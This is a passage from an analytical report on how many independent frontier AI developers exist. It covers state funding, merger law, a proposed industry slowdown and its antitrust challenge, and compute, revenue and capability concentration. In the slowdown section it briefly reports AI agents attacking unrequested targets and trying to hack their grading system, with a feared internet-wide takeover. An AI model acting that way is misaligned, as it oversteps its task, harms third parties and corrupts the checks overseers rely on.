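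China spends far more and spreads the money more widely. A national chip fund raised 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) in 2024 and helped set up a 60 billion yuan AI fund in January 2025. City governments also invest, often competing with one another. In March 2025, Z.ai, then called Zhipu, raised money from state investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu within a few weeks. In July it released GLM-4.5, the model that brought it close to the frontier.

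Z.ai is the best example of public money helping a new rival catch up, although it also had private investors and years of research at Tsinghua University behind it. DeepSeek reached the frontier using a hedge fund's profits, which is evidence against giving the state too much credit. Beijing's main contribution may have been to let many companies compete instead of backing a single champion.

Chinese developers are more independent of one another than of the state. Since August 2023 they have had to register chatbots and similar services with the authorities before offering them to the public, so the government can stop any of them. Officials also press developers to use Chinese chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips at the authorities' urging. The attempt failed, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training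 and fell behind schedule. China has more laboratories than most markets, but a government policy mistake could hold back all of them.

The European Union has concentrated on shared equipment. In February 2025 the European Commission announced an initial €20 billion for "gigafactories", computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Public money would cover part of the construction cost and private investors would cover the rest. Companies and researchers could use the centres without building their own.

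Whether a gigafactory adds frontier developers depends on how its managers divide access to its chips. If ten companies split its 100,000 chips equally, each gets 10,000, which is enough for many useful models but not to match a rival that trains on hundreds of thousands. If one company has the whole centre for months, Europe is backing that developer over the others, and the company still has only as many chips as xAI had in one cluster in 2024. The gigafactories have not yet produced a model near the frontier, and Mistral, the European developer that has come closest, grew mainly on private investment.

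Abu Dhabi tried to create a developer directly. Its government funds the Technology Innovation Institute, which released Falcon 180B in September 2023. The model led a popular ranking of open models at the time and performed between OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the state had briefly added a developer not far behind the leaders. The institute then turned to much smaller models as the cost of keeping up rose.

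Abu Dhabi now also invests in other countries' developers. MGX, the fund financing part of Stargate, has bought small stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that give it no control over the companies. A government that owned one promising laboratory now owns parts of three American competitors, so it has less reason to fund another developer.

### The Pentagon's "Last Supper"

A government can sharply reduce the number of its suppliers without owning them, as the American defence industry shows. In 1993 Defense Secretary Les Aspin invited the heads of the largest defence companies to a dinner at the Pentagon, which Norman Augustine, who ran Martin Marietta, called the Last Supper. The Cold War was over, and spending on weapons had fallen by roughly half since the mid-1980s. Aspin's deputy, William Perry, told the guests that the government could no longer support them all and that it expected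 many of them to disappear within five years.

Officials encouraged mergers by letting companies charge part of the cost of combining to their government contracts, expecting the Pentagon to save money later. The companies chose their own partners. Northrop bought Grumman in 1994, Lockheed merged with Martin Marietta in 1995, and Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997. The government changed course in 1998, when it sued to stop Lockheed Martin from buying Northrop Grumman.

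A Pentagon review in 2022 found that the number of major aerospace and defence contractors had fallen from 51 in the 1990s to five. The number of tactical missile suppliers fell from 13 to three, and the number of fixed-wing aircraft makers from eight to three. If all the missile suppliers had been the same size, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration would have risen from 769 to 3,333. The review called the lack of competition a national security problem and recommended tougher scrutiny of mergers. New companies such as SpaceX did enter parts of the market, but only after many years.

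AI developers are less likely to consolidate as the defence companies did, at least for now, because their position differs in two ways. The Pentagon was almost the only customer for missiles and fighter aircraft, so the companies that made them could not survive without its orders. AI developers earn most of their money from other customers. Their revenue is also growing, whereas the defence companies were competing for a shrinking budget.

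Both differences could fade in a slump. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to buying enormous amounts of compute for years to come. If revenue fell and one of them faced bankruptcy, officials might prefer a merger with a rival to losing its researchers and models or seeing it sold abroad. The government could approve the merger, and perhaps help pay for it, which would leave it with one fewer supplier even though it had never planned a national project.

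### More rivals abroad, fewer at home

The same policy can increase the number of developers worldwide while reducing it within a country. Suppose that the US has five equal frontier developers and no other country has any. The US merges its five into one, and four other governments each respond by founding a developer. The world still has five developers, but if the American project keeps 80% of the market and each newcomer has 5%, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration rises from 2,000 to 6,500. An American agency that cannot buy foreign models would go from five suppliers to one.

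The four newcomers offer some protection against one actor dominating the world, because they answer to different governments. They do little to protect Americans if the US government misuses its own project, since no domestic rival is left to expose the misuse or offer an alternative. They might not offer much protection abroad either if they trail the leader by a year or more.

Events up to December 2026 fit only half of this pattern. Governments outside the US have funded new developers, most of them well behind the leaders, and Chinese state money has helped a few get close to the leaders. The US government has not merged any American developers and has mostly worked with several at once, as in the Genesis Mission and the 2025 defence contracts. Its treatment of Anthropic is the main exception, and the courts have so far blocked the most extreme part of that treatment.

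That treatment may encourage new projects abroad. When Anthropic had to disable its newest models in June, customers in allied countries lost access too, though their governments had no part in the decision. A country that already worried about relying on American AI now has a concrete reason to pay for its own, even if it costs more and is less capable.

Many of these projects would still depend on the US for chips. Gulf states need American export licences for the most advanced ones, and in November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips for G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company. Washington can therefore limit how large some foreign rivals become. Its export controls pushed China to develop its own chips, but a smaller country would find this much harder.

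## Whether competition law can keep developers apart

A government that wants several independent developers can use competition law to stop them from combining. The competition authority can block a deal only if the deal legally counts as a merger, is large enough to review, and would substantially reduce competition. Most reviews of AI partnerships went no further than deciding whether the deal was a merger.

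The CMA, the UK's competition authority, has examined more of these deals in public than any other authority. Under UK law, two companies merge when one gains any of three levels of control over the other. The lowest is material influence, which means the company can affect the other's policy (its strategy and how it behaves in the market), for example by vetoing a proposal. With de facto control, it can decide that policy, even without a majority of votes. A controlling interest is outright legal control. A move from one level to a higher one counts as a new merger.

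The deal must also be big enough. Either the target's UK sales must exceed a threshold, or the two companies together must supply more than 25% of some product or service in the UK.

| Partnership | Decision | Was it a merger? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024 | No | A stake below 1% and contracts for compute and distribution did not give Microsoft material influence |
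| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024 | Yes, but cleared | Microsoft had taken over a working team and its know-how, but little competition was lost |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | No | Anthropic's UK sales and the companies' combined share were too small |
| Alphabet and Anthropic | November 2024 | No | Google had not gained material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | No | Microsoft already had material influence and had not gained control |

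The CMA dismissed the Amazon case on size alone, so it never decided whether Amazon could influence Anthropic. The threshold for UK sales was £70 million at the time and is now £100 million. Anthropic has since grown so much that a similar deal would probably qualify for review. If 1% of its late-2026 revenue came from the UK, its UK sales would be about $680 million a year, roughly five times the current threshold.

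The Inflection decision matters most for future deals because it established that hiring a team and licensing its technology can be a merger. The CMA also considered that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI, so it could count OpenAI's chatbot users alongside Microsoft's. Existing partnerships can therefore give the CMA jurisdiction over an investor's later deals.

### Influence without control

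The CMA started looking at Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023, weeks after Sam Altman's dismissal and return. Microsoft acknowledged during the investigation that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI since 2019. The CMA therefore had to establish whether that influence had grown into control, and it gave its answer in *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025).

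OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither control nor material influence over it. It later described five critical inputs that gave Microsoft potential leverage, though the public version of the CMA's decision omits what they were. Microsoft's hold on OpenAI's compute and its rights over OpenAI's technology were both sources of pressure. In early 2023 OpenAI discussed with Microsoft a plan to work with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, but the collaboration did not go ahead.

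Other evidence suggested that OpenAI was independent of Microsoft. OpenAI decided which models to develop, made a deal with Apple and raised money from new investors. In August 2023 it launched a version of ChatGPT for large businesses, approaching Microsoft's customers directly.

The CMA also played down Microsoft's part in the Altman crisis. OpenAI's board gave Microsoft less than an hour's notice of the dismissal and had very little direct contact with it afterwards. The CMA accepted that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but it did not think Microsoft had driven events. Microsoft was consulted only through Altman about who should join the new board. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a "high" level of material influence but could not determine OpenAI's policy.

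Microsoft escaped a full review partly because it had given up some of its power by loosening its exclusivity in January 2025, while the CMA was still investigating. It is hard to know how far the investigation encouraged this, since OpenAI also needed more chips than Microsoft would supply.

By then the CMA had lost its chance to review the original investment. It normally has four months from when a deal is completed or its important facts become public, whichever is later. In 2019 OpenAI sold nothing in the UK, and the CMA saw no reason to investigate. By the time OpenAI led the market, Microsoft had held its influence for years, and the CMA could review the relationship again only if Microsoft moved from influence to control. Any authority with a short deadline will struggle with investments in small laboratories, because it becomes obvious only later which investments matter.

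The formal inquiry opened on 4 March 2025 and closed the next day, after almost 15 months of preliminary work, according to the timetable in the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023). TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft's $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* quotes Rosa Curling of the campaign group Foxglove, who thought large technology companies had persuaded the prime minister to weaken the regulator. Ministers had replaced the CMA's chairman with a former head of Amazon's UK business in January 2025.

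The published reasoning is coherent without that explanation. But the CMA itself wrote that no "bright line" separates material influence from control, which leaves officials a good deal of discretion. The CMA also made no finding on whether the partnership harmed competition, so the word "cleared" in TechRadar's headline is an overstatement.

### The Inflection deal in Europe

The European Commission never reviewed Microsoft's deal with Inflection, although it considered the deal a merger. Inflection's sales were far below the level at which companies must notify the Commission of a deal. Seven EU countries asked the Commission to investigate anyway, under a rule that lets national authorities refer deals to it.

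On 3 September 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that a country cannot refer a deal to the Commission if its own law gives it no power to review the deal. The case concerned Illumina, a maker of gene-sequencing machines that had bought Grail, a cancer-test company with no sales in Europe. The seven countries then withdrew their requests for the Commission to review the Inflection deal, and the Commission closed the file later that month.

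Germany's Federal Cartel Office then examined the deal under a German threshold based on price, which was designed for start-ups that are valuable but sell little. In November 2024 the office found that taking over Inflection's staff together with a licence was a merger, and that the price was high enough to meet the threshold. But the office had no power to act because Inflection had not done enough business in Germany before the deal.

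Three authorities therefore agreed that this kind of deal can be a merger, but only the CMA could assess its effect on competition. Legislators could close this gap in review powers more easily than they could settle the dispute about influence and control. Several EU countries already let their authorities call in deals below the usual thresholds, and those countries can still refer such deals to the European Commission.

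### What US authorities can challenge

American authorities have wider powers on paper. Section 7 of the Clayton Act covers purchases of shares or assets that may substantially lessen competition, even if the investor does not gain control. There is also no four-month deadline for challenging a purchase. In 1957 the Supreme Court ruled against DuPont over a 23% stake in General Motors that DuPont had bought about forty years earlier. DuPont sold paint and fabrics to General Motors, and the court thought DuPont could use its shares to keep other suppliers out.

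DuPont's stake in General Motors is a close precedent for a cloud provider that owns part of a customer. But DuPont's shares carried votes, and General Motors bought a large part of its paint from DuPont. Amazon and Google have no votes at Anthropic, which buys enormous amounts of compute from both. The government would therefore find it much harder to show that either stake shuts out rival suppliers.

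Old deals are also difficult to undo. In November 2025 a federal judge rejected the FTC's attempt to separate Instagram and WhatsApp from Meta, more than a decade after Meta bought them. The FTC had failed to prove that Meta still had a monopoly, because the market had changed in the meantime. AI changes faster than social media, so a case that takes five years could easily end the same way.

In November 2024, after winning its case over Google's search monopoly, the Department of Justice asked the judge to make Google sell its AI investments, including its Anthropic shares. Anthropic objected that it would lose an important source of capital. The department dropped the demand in March 2025. Forcing out a cloud investor protects a developer's independence only if someone else will pay for its compute.

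Under American law, companies must report purchases of shares or assets above a threshold of about $134 million in 2026, then wait, usually for 30 days, while officials decide whether to investigate. Licence-and-hire deals do not normally have to be reported, because hiring people is not an asset purchase and a non-exclusive licence does not usually count as one. The authorities can still investigate these deals, but only after the researchers have moved.

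US antitrust agencies have opened several inquiries into deals between large technology companies and AI developers. In 2024 the FTC began asking whether Microsoft had structured its deal with Inflection to avoid a review, and it asked Amazon about its deal with Adept. In 2025 the Department of Justice looked into Google's deal with Character.AI. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, promised in January 2026 to examine such deals more closely. None of these inquiries appears to have led to a court challenge by early December.

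Even if a challenge succeeded, the court would still have to decide what to order. It cannot make researchers return to a start-up they have left, as it can make a company sell a factory or cancel a licence. It might bar the buyer from enforcing confidentiality terms, or release the start-up's remaining staff from theirs, but either order would help only if some of the team still wanted to compete.

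SpaceX's purchase of Cursor was an ordinary acquisition, so it needed regulatory approval. The Next Web reported that approval came about two months after the binding agreement in June 2026. US authorities rarely explain why they clear a deal, and they published no reasoning for this one. The speed suggests that they saw little overlap between a coding assistant and SpaceX's AI business. Any challenge would have had to argue that Cursor might have become a competitor, and courts want evidence that a company was likely to enter a market. The FTC moved even faster on another of Musk's purchases that June, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *FTC clears Musk to acquire SpaceX alumni startup Mesh Optical Technologies*.

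### A proposal to slow down together

Rivals can also stop competing by agreement, without merging. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If three or four developers agreed on how fast to improve their models, each would keep its owners, researchers and market share, but they would set that pace together.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed such coordination in September 2026. One reason he gives in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) is that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because models were helping to build their successors. The other is an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that was grading them. He feared that within six to twelve months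 a more capable swarm could take over computers across the whole internet.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others followed. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Finally, their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He thinks even an extra year or two spent making models safer could greatly reduce the danger. He acknowledges that some coordination between companies is "legally challenging" and would need government support.

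A developer might want an agreement with its rivals instead of simply slowing down on its own. Suppose, for example, that developers A and B each make $10 billion a year while racing. If A slows down alone, it saves $3 billion on training but loses $7 billion of profit as customers leave for B, so it makes $6 billion. If both slow down, customers have no faster developer to switch to, so each company keeps its customers, saves $3 billion and makes $13 billion.

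A safety researcher can read these figures as proof that companies need to coordinate, because a careful developer that acts alone does worse in the market. A competition lawyer can read them as a description of a cartel, because both companies earn more while customers wait longer for better models. The profits are the same whatever the motive, so an authority has to look at what the companies have agreed to do.

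American courts are unsympathetic to the argument that competition itself is dangerous. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a professional society's rule that stopped engineers from bidding against one another on price. The society had argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court replied that Congress, not the engineers, had to decide whether competition was bad for safety.

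Governments have also acted against companies that agreed to hold back technology. In 1969 American carmakers settled a federal lawsuit accusing them of conspiring to delay pollution controls. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required.

But those companies were delaying a safety improvement, whereas Amodei wants to delay a product until it is safer. A closer European precedent is an agreement among washing machine makers to stop selling their least efficient models. The Commission allowed it in 1999 because the electricity savings outweighed the loss of choice. EU law has an explicit exemption for agreements that bring technical or economic progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit. Developers would have to show that a slowdown was necessary for those benefits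 and left enough competition. That would be easier for a ban on one dangerous practice than for a general limit on the pace of development.

### Objections to an exemption

OpenAI's head of policy, Chris Lehane, revealed on 15 September that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, reports that Amodei wanted the government to mediate or issue waivers, but Lehane did not expect to need one. Lehane pointed out that airlines may already share sensitive safety information. The Obama administration also confirmed that companies could exchange information about cyberattacks.

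These precedents cover part of what Amodei proposed. Airlines tell one another about faulty components, but they do not agree to delay buying better aircraft. Similarly, developers could probably share safety test results or warn one another about an attack. An agreement on when to train or release the next model would go well beyond these precedents.

To remove the doubt, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill in July that would exempt AI developers from antitrust law when they cooperate on security threats. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators also tried to attach an AI exemption to the annual defence bill.

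The administration was hostile to the request. Ferguson said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that asked for both regulation and an exemption, because the regulation could keep out newcomers while the exemption let incumbents cooperate. Officials compared the request to digging a moat, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, but the attorney general, Todd Blanche, did not want to prejudge the matter. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere, called the proposal a cartel under another name.

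These critics have interests of their own. Cohere competes with the companies that would set the standards, and the administration had long opposed more regulation of AI. Other critics have no commercial stake. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race is dangerous, but observes that Anthropic is winning it and was about to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that froze everyone's position would benefit the leader most. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose another way of organising talks on safety.

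Amodei's best defence against the charge of self-interest is his use of outside evaluators. If they had real access, they could check whether developers used the extra time for safety work. But they could not determine whether the slowdown protected leading developers from newcomers, and smaller companies would still have reason to worry about standards they had no part in writing.

### The consumers' lawsuit

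On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they claim that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They say this made their subscriptions less valuable, and they are seeking an injunction and triple damages.

According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's favourable reply as acceptance, and they say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Musk also responded favourably to the essay. The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

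The plaintiffs also cite the talk of waivers as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, and the next day Lehane disclosed the joint work.

Altman's statement helps them more than Amodei's does, because someone who says a conversation needs a waiver may well be putting it off until he has one. If courts punished companies for raising the question, fewer would raise it. But a company that says it will not wait has to explain what it is doing in the meantime.

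The outcome should depend on what the companies discussed during those weeks. Comparing safety tests would probably be legal, but agreeing on how long to hold back their next models probably would not. The plaintiffs have no internal documents, and Stan reports no confidential witnesses. A judge who thinks the public statements show only similar opinions could dismiss the case before the companies have to hand over any emails. If it continues, the plaintiffs must still prove that models would have improved faster without the agreement, which is hard because nobody can observe what would have happened.

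The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Such an objection would be unlikely to succeed, because US courts protect joint lobbying even when its purpose is to limit competition. Rivals may therefore ask the government to impose a slowdown that they could not lawfully agree on among themselves.

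The debate has since moved in that direction. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It left the companies mostly to police themselves, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes an administration that wanted them to press ahead.

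*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlined legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Developers that obeyed such a law would not be conspiring. But Ferguson's worry about newcomers would remain, because a start-up might find the audits and tests much harder to afford than Anthropic would.

### What the law cannot prevent

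Competition law is strongest against an open purchase of one leading developer by another. The buyer would have to report the deal to the authorities and wait before completing it, and the authorities would have an easy case based on market share. If OpenAI and Anthropic revived their merger talks of November 2023, they should expect a long review before they could combine.

The authorities have far less power over the other routes to consolidation. Merger law cannot stop a developer from falling behind or from giving up frontier training because it costs too much. A contract that commits a developer to one supplier for ten years may be lawful, and the supplier's power over the developer may become clear only when the developer cannot pay. If the supplier then took control in return for easier terms, the authorities could review the deal as a merger.

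Competition authorities might have to approve a merger between AI developers if one of them were failing. US law accepts a "failing firm" defence when a company cannot pay its debts, cannot recover through bankruptcy proceedings and has found no buyer that would do less harm to competition. If Anthropic collapsed and both Google and Amazon offered to buy it, the authorities would have reason to prefer Amazon, whose own models are further from the frontier. If only Google could afford the compute, the authorities might have to choose between letting two leading developers merge and letting Anthropic close.

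Governments can also set competition rules aside. In 2008 the UK's competition authority warned that a merger of the banks Lloyds TSB and HBOS could harm customers. But HBOS was close to failure, so ministers made financial stability a legal ground for approving mergers and then approved this one.

The US already has a similar tool for cooperation between rivals. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the president arrange "voluntary agreements" among companies for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. The government used Section 708 during the Covid pandemic to let competing companies coordinate medical supplies. An administration that wanted developers to pool chips or research could try the same route without waiting for Congress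 to pass an exemption for AI.

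## Whether the leaders are pulling away and how few could remain

Competition law cannot stop a developer from winning customers with a better model. If the leaders are pulling away, the frontier could shrink to one or two developers without any merger for an authority to review. Measures of compute, capability and revenue differ on whether the lead is growing.

### Compute by owner and by user

Ownership of AI chips has become more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had the most, thanks to the TPU chips it designs. If the five companies' shares were equal, they would add about 1,010 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) in 2025 (5 × 14.2²), up from about 790 in early 2024. The true figures are higher because the shares are unequal. Chinese companies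 together owned just over 5%, and their share has been falling.

Owners rent much of this compute to others, so use matters more than ownership for counting developers. Epoch AI estimates how much compute five American developers used in December 2025, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. The last column of the table converts each developer's shortfall into time. It assumes that frontier compute grows fourfold a year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025:

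months behind = 12 × ln(OpenAI's compute / the developer's compute) / ln 4,

where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Developer | H100-equivalents used | Share of the five | Months behind OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28.4% | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 25.8% | 0.8 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19.4% | 3.3 |
| Meta | 996,000 | 16.3% | 4.8 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 10.0% | 9.0 |

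The HHI for these five is about 2,220, not far above the 2,000 that five developers of equal size would give. The estimates are rough, and Google DeepMind's figure could be from 1 million to 2.5 million, so it may have been ahead of OpenAI. Even at 2.5 million, the HHI would be only about 2,450.

The index is much lower if the market includes everyone who uses AI chips, because the five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. If they used exactly half, each developer's share would halve, and together they would contribute only about 555 points. Both calculations are correct, but the higher figure describes competition among frontier developers and leaves out the computing power that others use.

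That outside reserve is shrinking. OpenAI's compute grew 17-fold in two years, or about fourfold a year, from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023. Worldwide, the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. By the end of 2025, OpenAI was using 10% to 15% of the world total. *Compute Forecast*, a 2025 supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, projected that the two or three largest developers would each reach 15% to 20%.

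The leaders' use of AI compute cannot grow faster than the world's supply for long. If the five used 45% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and their use grows 3.5-fold a year while the total grows 2.5-fold, they would be using every AI chip in the world by the spring of 2028. Before then, each developer's growth would start to reduce the number of chips available to the other four or to everyone else who needs them.

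The gap between the leaders may be closing. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If compute grows as fast as spending, Anthropic would catch up with OpenAI in the spring of 2027.

### Capability

Leads in capability have mostly shrunk since 2023, when GPT-4 had no close rival. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* uses a ranking based on which answers people prefer. The top model's rating was 4.9% above the runner-up's in 2023 and 0.7% above it a year later. Over roughly the same period, the top model's lead over the tenth-placed model fell from 11.9% to 5.4%. Percentages have no natural meaning for this kind of rating, but both leads clearly shrank. By 2026 Anthropic and Google each led on a different measure, so the order of the top two depended on the test.

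Fifth place is harder to identify, since xAI, Meta or one of several Chinese laboratories could hold it, but its distance from the frontier can be estimated indirectly from open-weight models. The best of these come from Chinese developers outside the top three and trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months in the first part of 2026. The fourth-best developer therefore cannot have been much further behind than that, and the fifth probably trailed by a similar amount.

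The gap between open-weight and closed models may have stopped narrowing. Epoch AI found it slightly wider than in October 2025. It is wider than average in cybersecurity, where Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model, scored in October 2026 at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Averages can therefore understate how far open-weight models lag, particularly in the skills that governments worry about most.

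### Revenue

Revenue started out far more concentrated than compute. At the end of 2023, OpenAI had annualized revenue of roughly $2 billion and Anthropic about $100 million, which gives an HHI of around 9,000 for the two. By January 2026, Anthropic's had passed $9 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. The two companies' combined annualized revenue was then about $30 billion, which puts the HHI at 5,800. In August, the combined figure was $105 billion and Anthropic's share was between half and two-thirds, so the HHI was between 5,000, the minimum for two firms, and about 5,560.

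These figures leave out Google, which does not report its models' revenue separately. If that revenue were $25 billion a year, for example, the index for the three companies would be about 3,600.

A concentration index can barely change even when a market gets a new leader. The investment firm Menlo Ventures, which owns part of Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that OpenAI's share of what companies pay for access to language models had fallen from 50% to 27% in two years, while Anthropic's had risen from 12% to 40% and Google's from 7% to 21%. These shifts raised the three companies' combined contribution to the index only from about 2,690 to 2,770.

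Anthropic could still pull far ahead of its rivals. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, its revenue has grown about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. If they started with equal revenue and kept growing at those rates, Anthropic would have about three-quarters of their combined revenue within a year. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's growth slowed to 45% over the third quarter of 2026. That is equivalent to 4.4-fold a year, much closer to OpenAI's pace. He partly attributes the slowdown to Anthropic's models, some of which users disliked at a time when OpenAI's were impressive.

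### Why the measures disagree

China is the clearest case of followers copying capability cheaply. Its companies own a twentieth of the world's AI compute, and the six leading ones earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic, yet the best Chinese models are only months behind. However, most customer spending still goes to the best models overall.

A company's total compute is also an imperfect guide to its position in AI. Meta used nearly as much as Anthropic in December 2025 but had neither a leading model nor comparable sales. Google owns more chips than anyone, but much of its compute goes to cloud customers and other parts of the company rather than to DeepMind. It is also debatable whether the compute Amazon uses to run Claude for its own cloud customers counts as Anthropic's.

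The number of independent developers can be judged by capability, which shows who is at the frontier, and by revenue, which shows who can afford to stay there. Measured by capability, the field was wider in 2026 than in 2023. Measured by revenue, it had grown from one company to two, and Google could fund its AI work from its other businesses. Neither measure suggests that a single developer was pulling away from the rest, though that could change if a lead in AI started to help a developer extend that lead.

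### How AI could speed up its own development

AI developers now use their models to write code, run experiments and monitor the training of new models. Better models let researchers test more ideas, which leads to better models sooner. The most extreme form of this process is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without people directing each step. In a paper that Fortune (2026) reported on in June, Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but could come sooner than most institutions expect.

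The speedup from this feedback loop can level off. Suppose a new model makes research 10% faster, the resulting model adds another 5%, and the one after that 2.5%. If the gains keep halving, they add up to 20%. If each gain were instead larger than the one before, progress would keep accelerating until something else ran short, most likely the compute needed for experiments. Whitfill and Cunningham of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, discussed whether the gains would shrink or grow in a July 2026 commentary on a new economic model of the feedback.

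OpenAI has published the most detail about its own case. In October 2026, its agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents, so the increases may not be due entirely to better models.

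Success rates also vary by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs models for customers. A researcher who had only two-to-four-hour tasks, and spent no time on the 46% that agents finished, would get through about 1.85 times as many (1 / (1 − 0.46)). For the customer code, the figure would be 1.33 times. Checking the agents' work would reduce the gain, while having agents do jobs nobody had time for would increase it. In its September report *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI expected overall progress to lag behind such measures because research has many possible bottlenecks.

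OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute. Taken literally, that makes the agents worth about as much as 43% more compute (1 / 0.7), roughly the difference in compute between OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2025. All the leading developers have such agents and sell good versions to anyone who pays, so none has the decisive advantage that it would have if only it had them.

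### Two accounts from Google and one from Anthropic

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Some parts of the work were being automated, but people remained involved. But on 29 November, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement had been a major factor in the lab's recent gains. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process ran on its own.

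Both statements can be true. If further advances are getting harder to find, AI could do a growing share of the work while the overall pace stays the same. Google also released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and mid-November, most of them after the report, though frequent releases don't necessarily mean faster progress. The statements were also meant for different audiences, and there is more reason to appear ahead of competitors in a newspaper interview than in a safety report, where a finding of rapid acceleration would raise awkward questions about safeguards.

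The strongest evidence of a speed-up comes from Anthropic. Staff from METR spent 11 weeks examining its internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks roughly twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how they analysed the tests. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4 times.

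Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calls the removal irresponsible. He is also sceptical of the wider story. He calculates that, at 80% reliability, estimates based on test scores put the length of task that AI can handle at 33 times what OpenAI's internal data show and 41 times what Google's do.

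Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's stock market prospectus as telling investors that the company's core plan is "closing the loop" and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. A prospectus has to list risks, so some exaggeration is normal, but a company that believes this has a strong reason to race. The prospectus also states that Anthropic "may imminently meet" a threshold in its own safety policy, which it would cross if AI made progress twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, says she thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

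### Whether a lead compounds

Faster research makes a lead more valuable without necessarily making it longer. If a follower is four months behind and both developers double their pace once their models reach a certain level, the follower reaches that level four months after the leader and stays four months behind. But once both have sped up, four months contain as much progress as eight did before, so a customer or an army comparing the two on a given day would see a gap twice as large.

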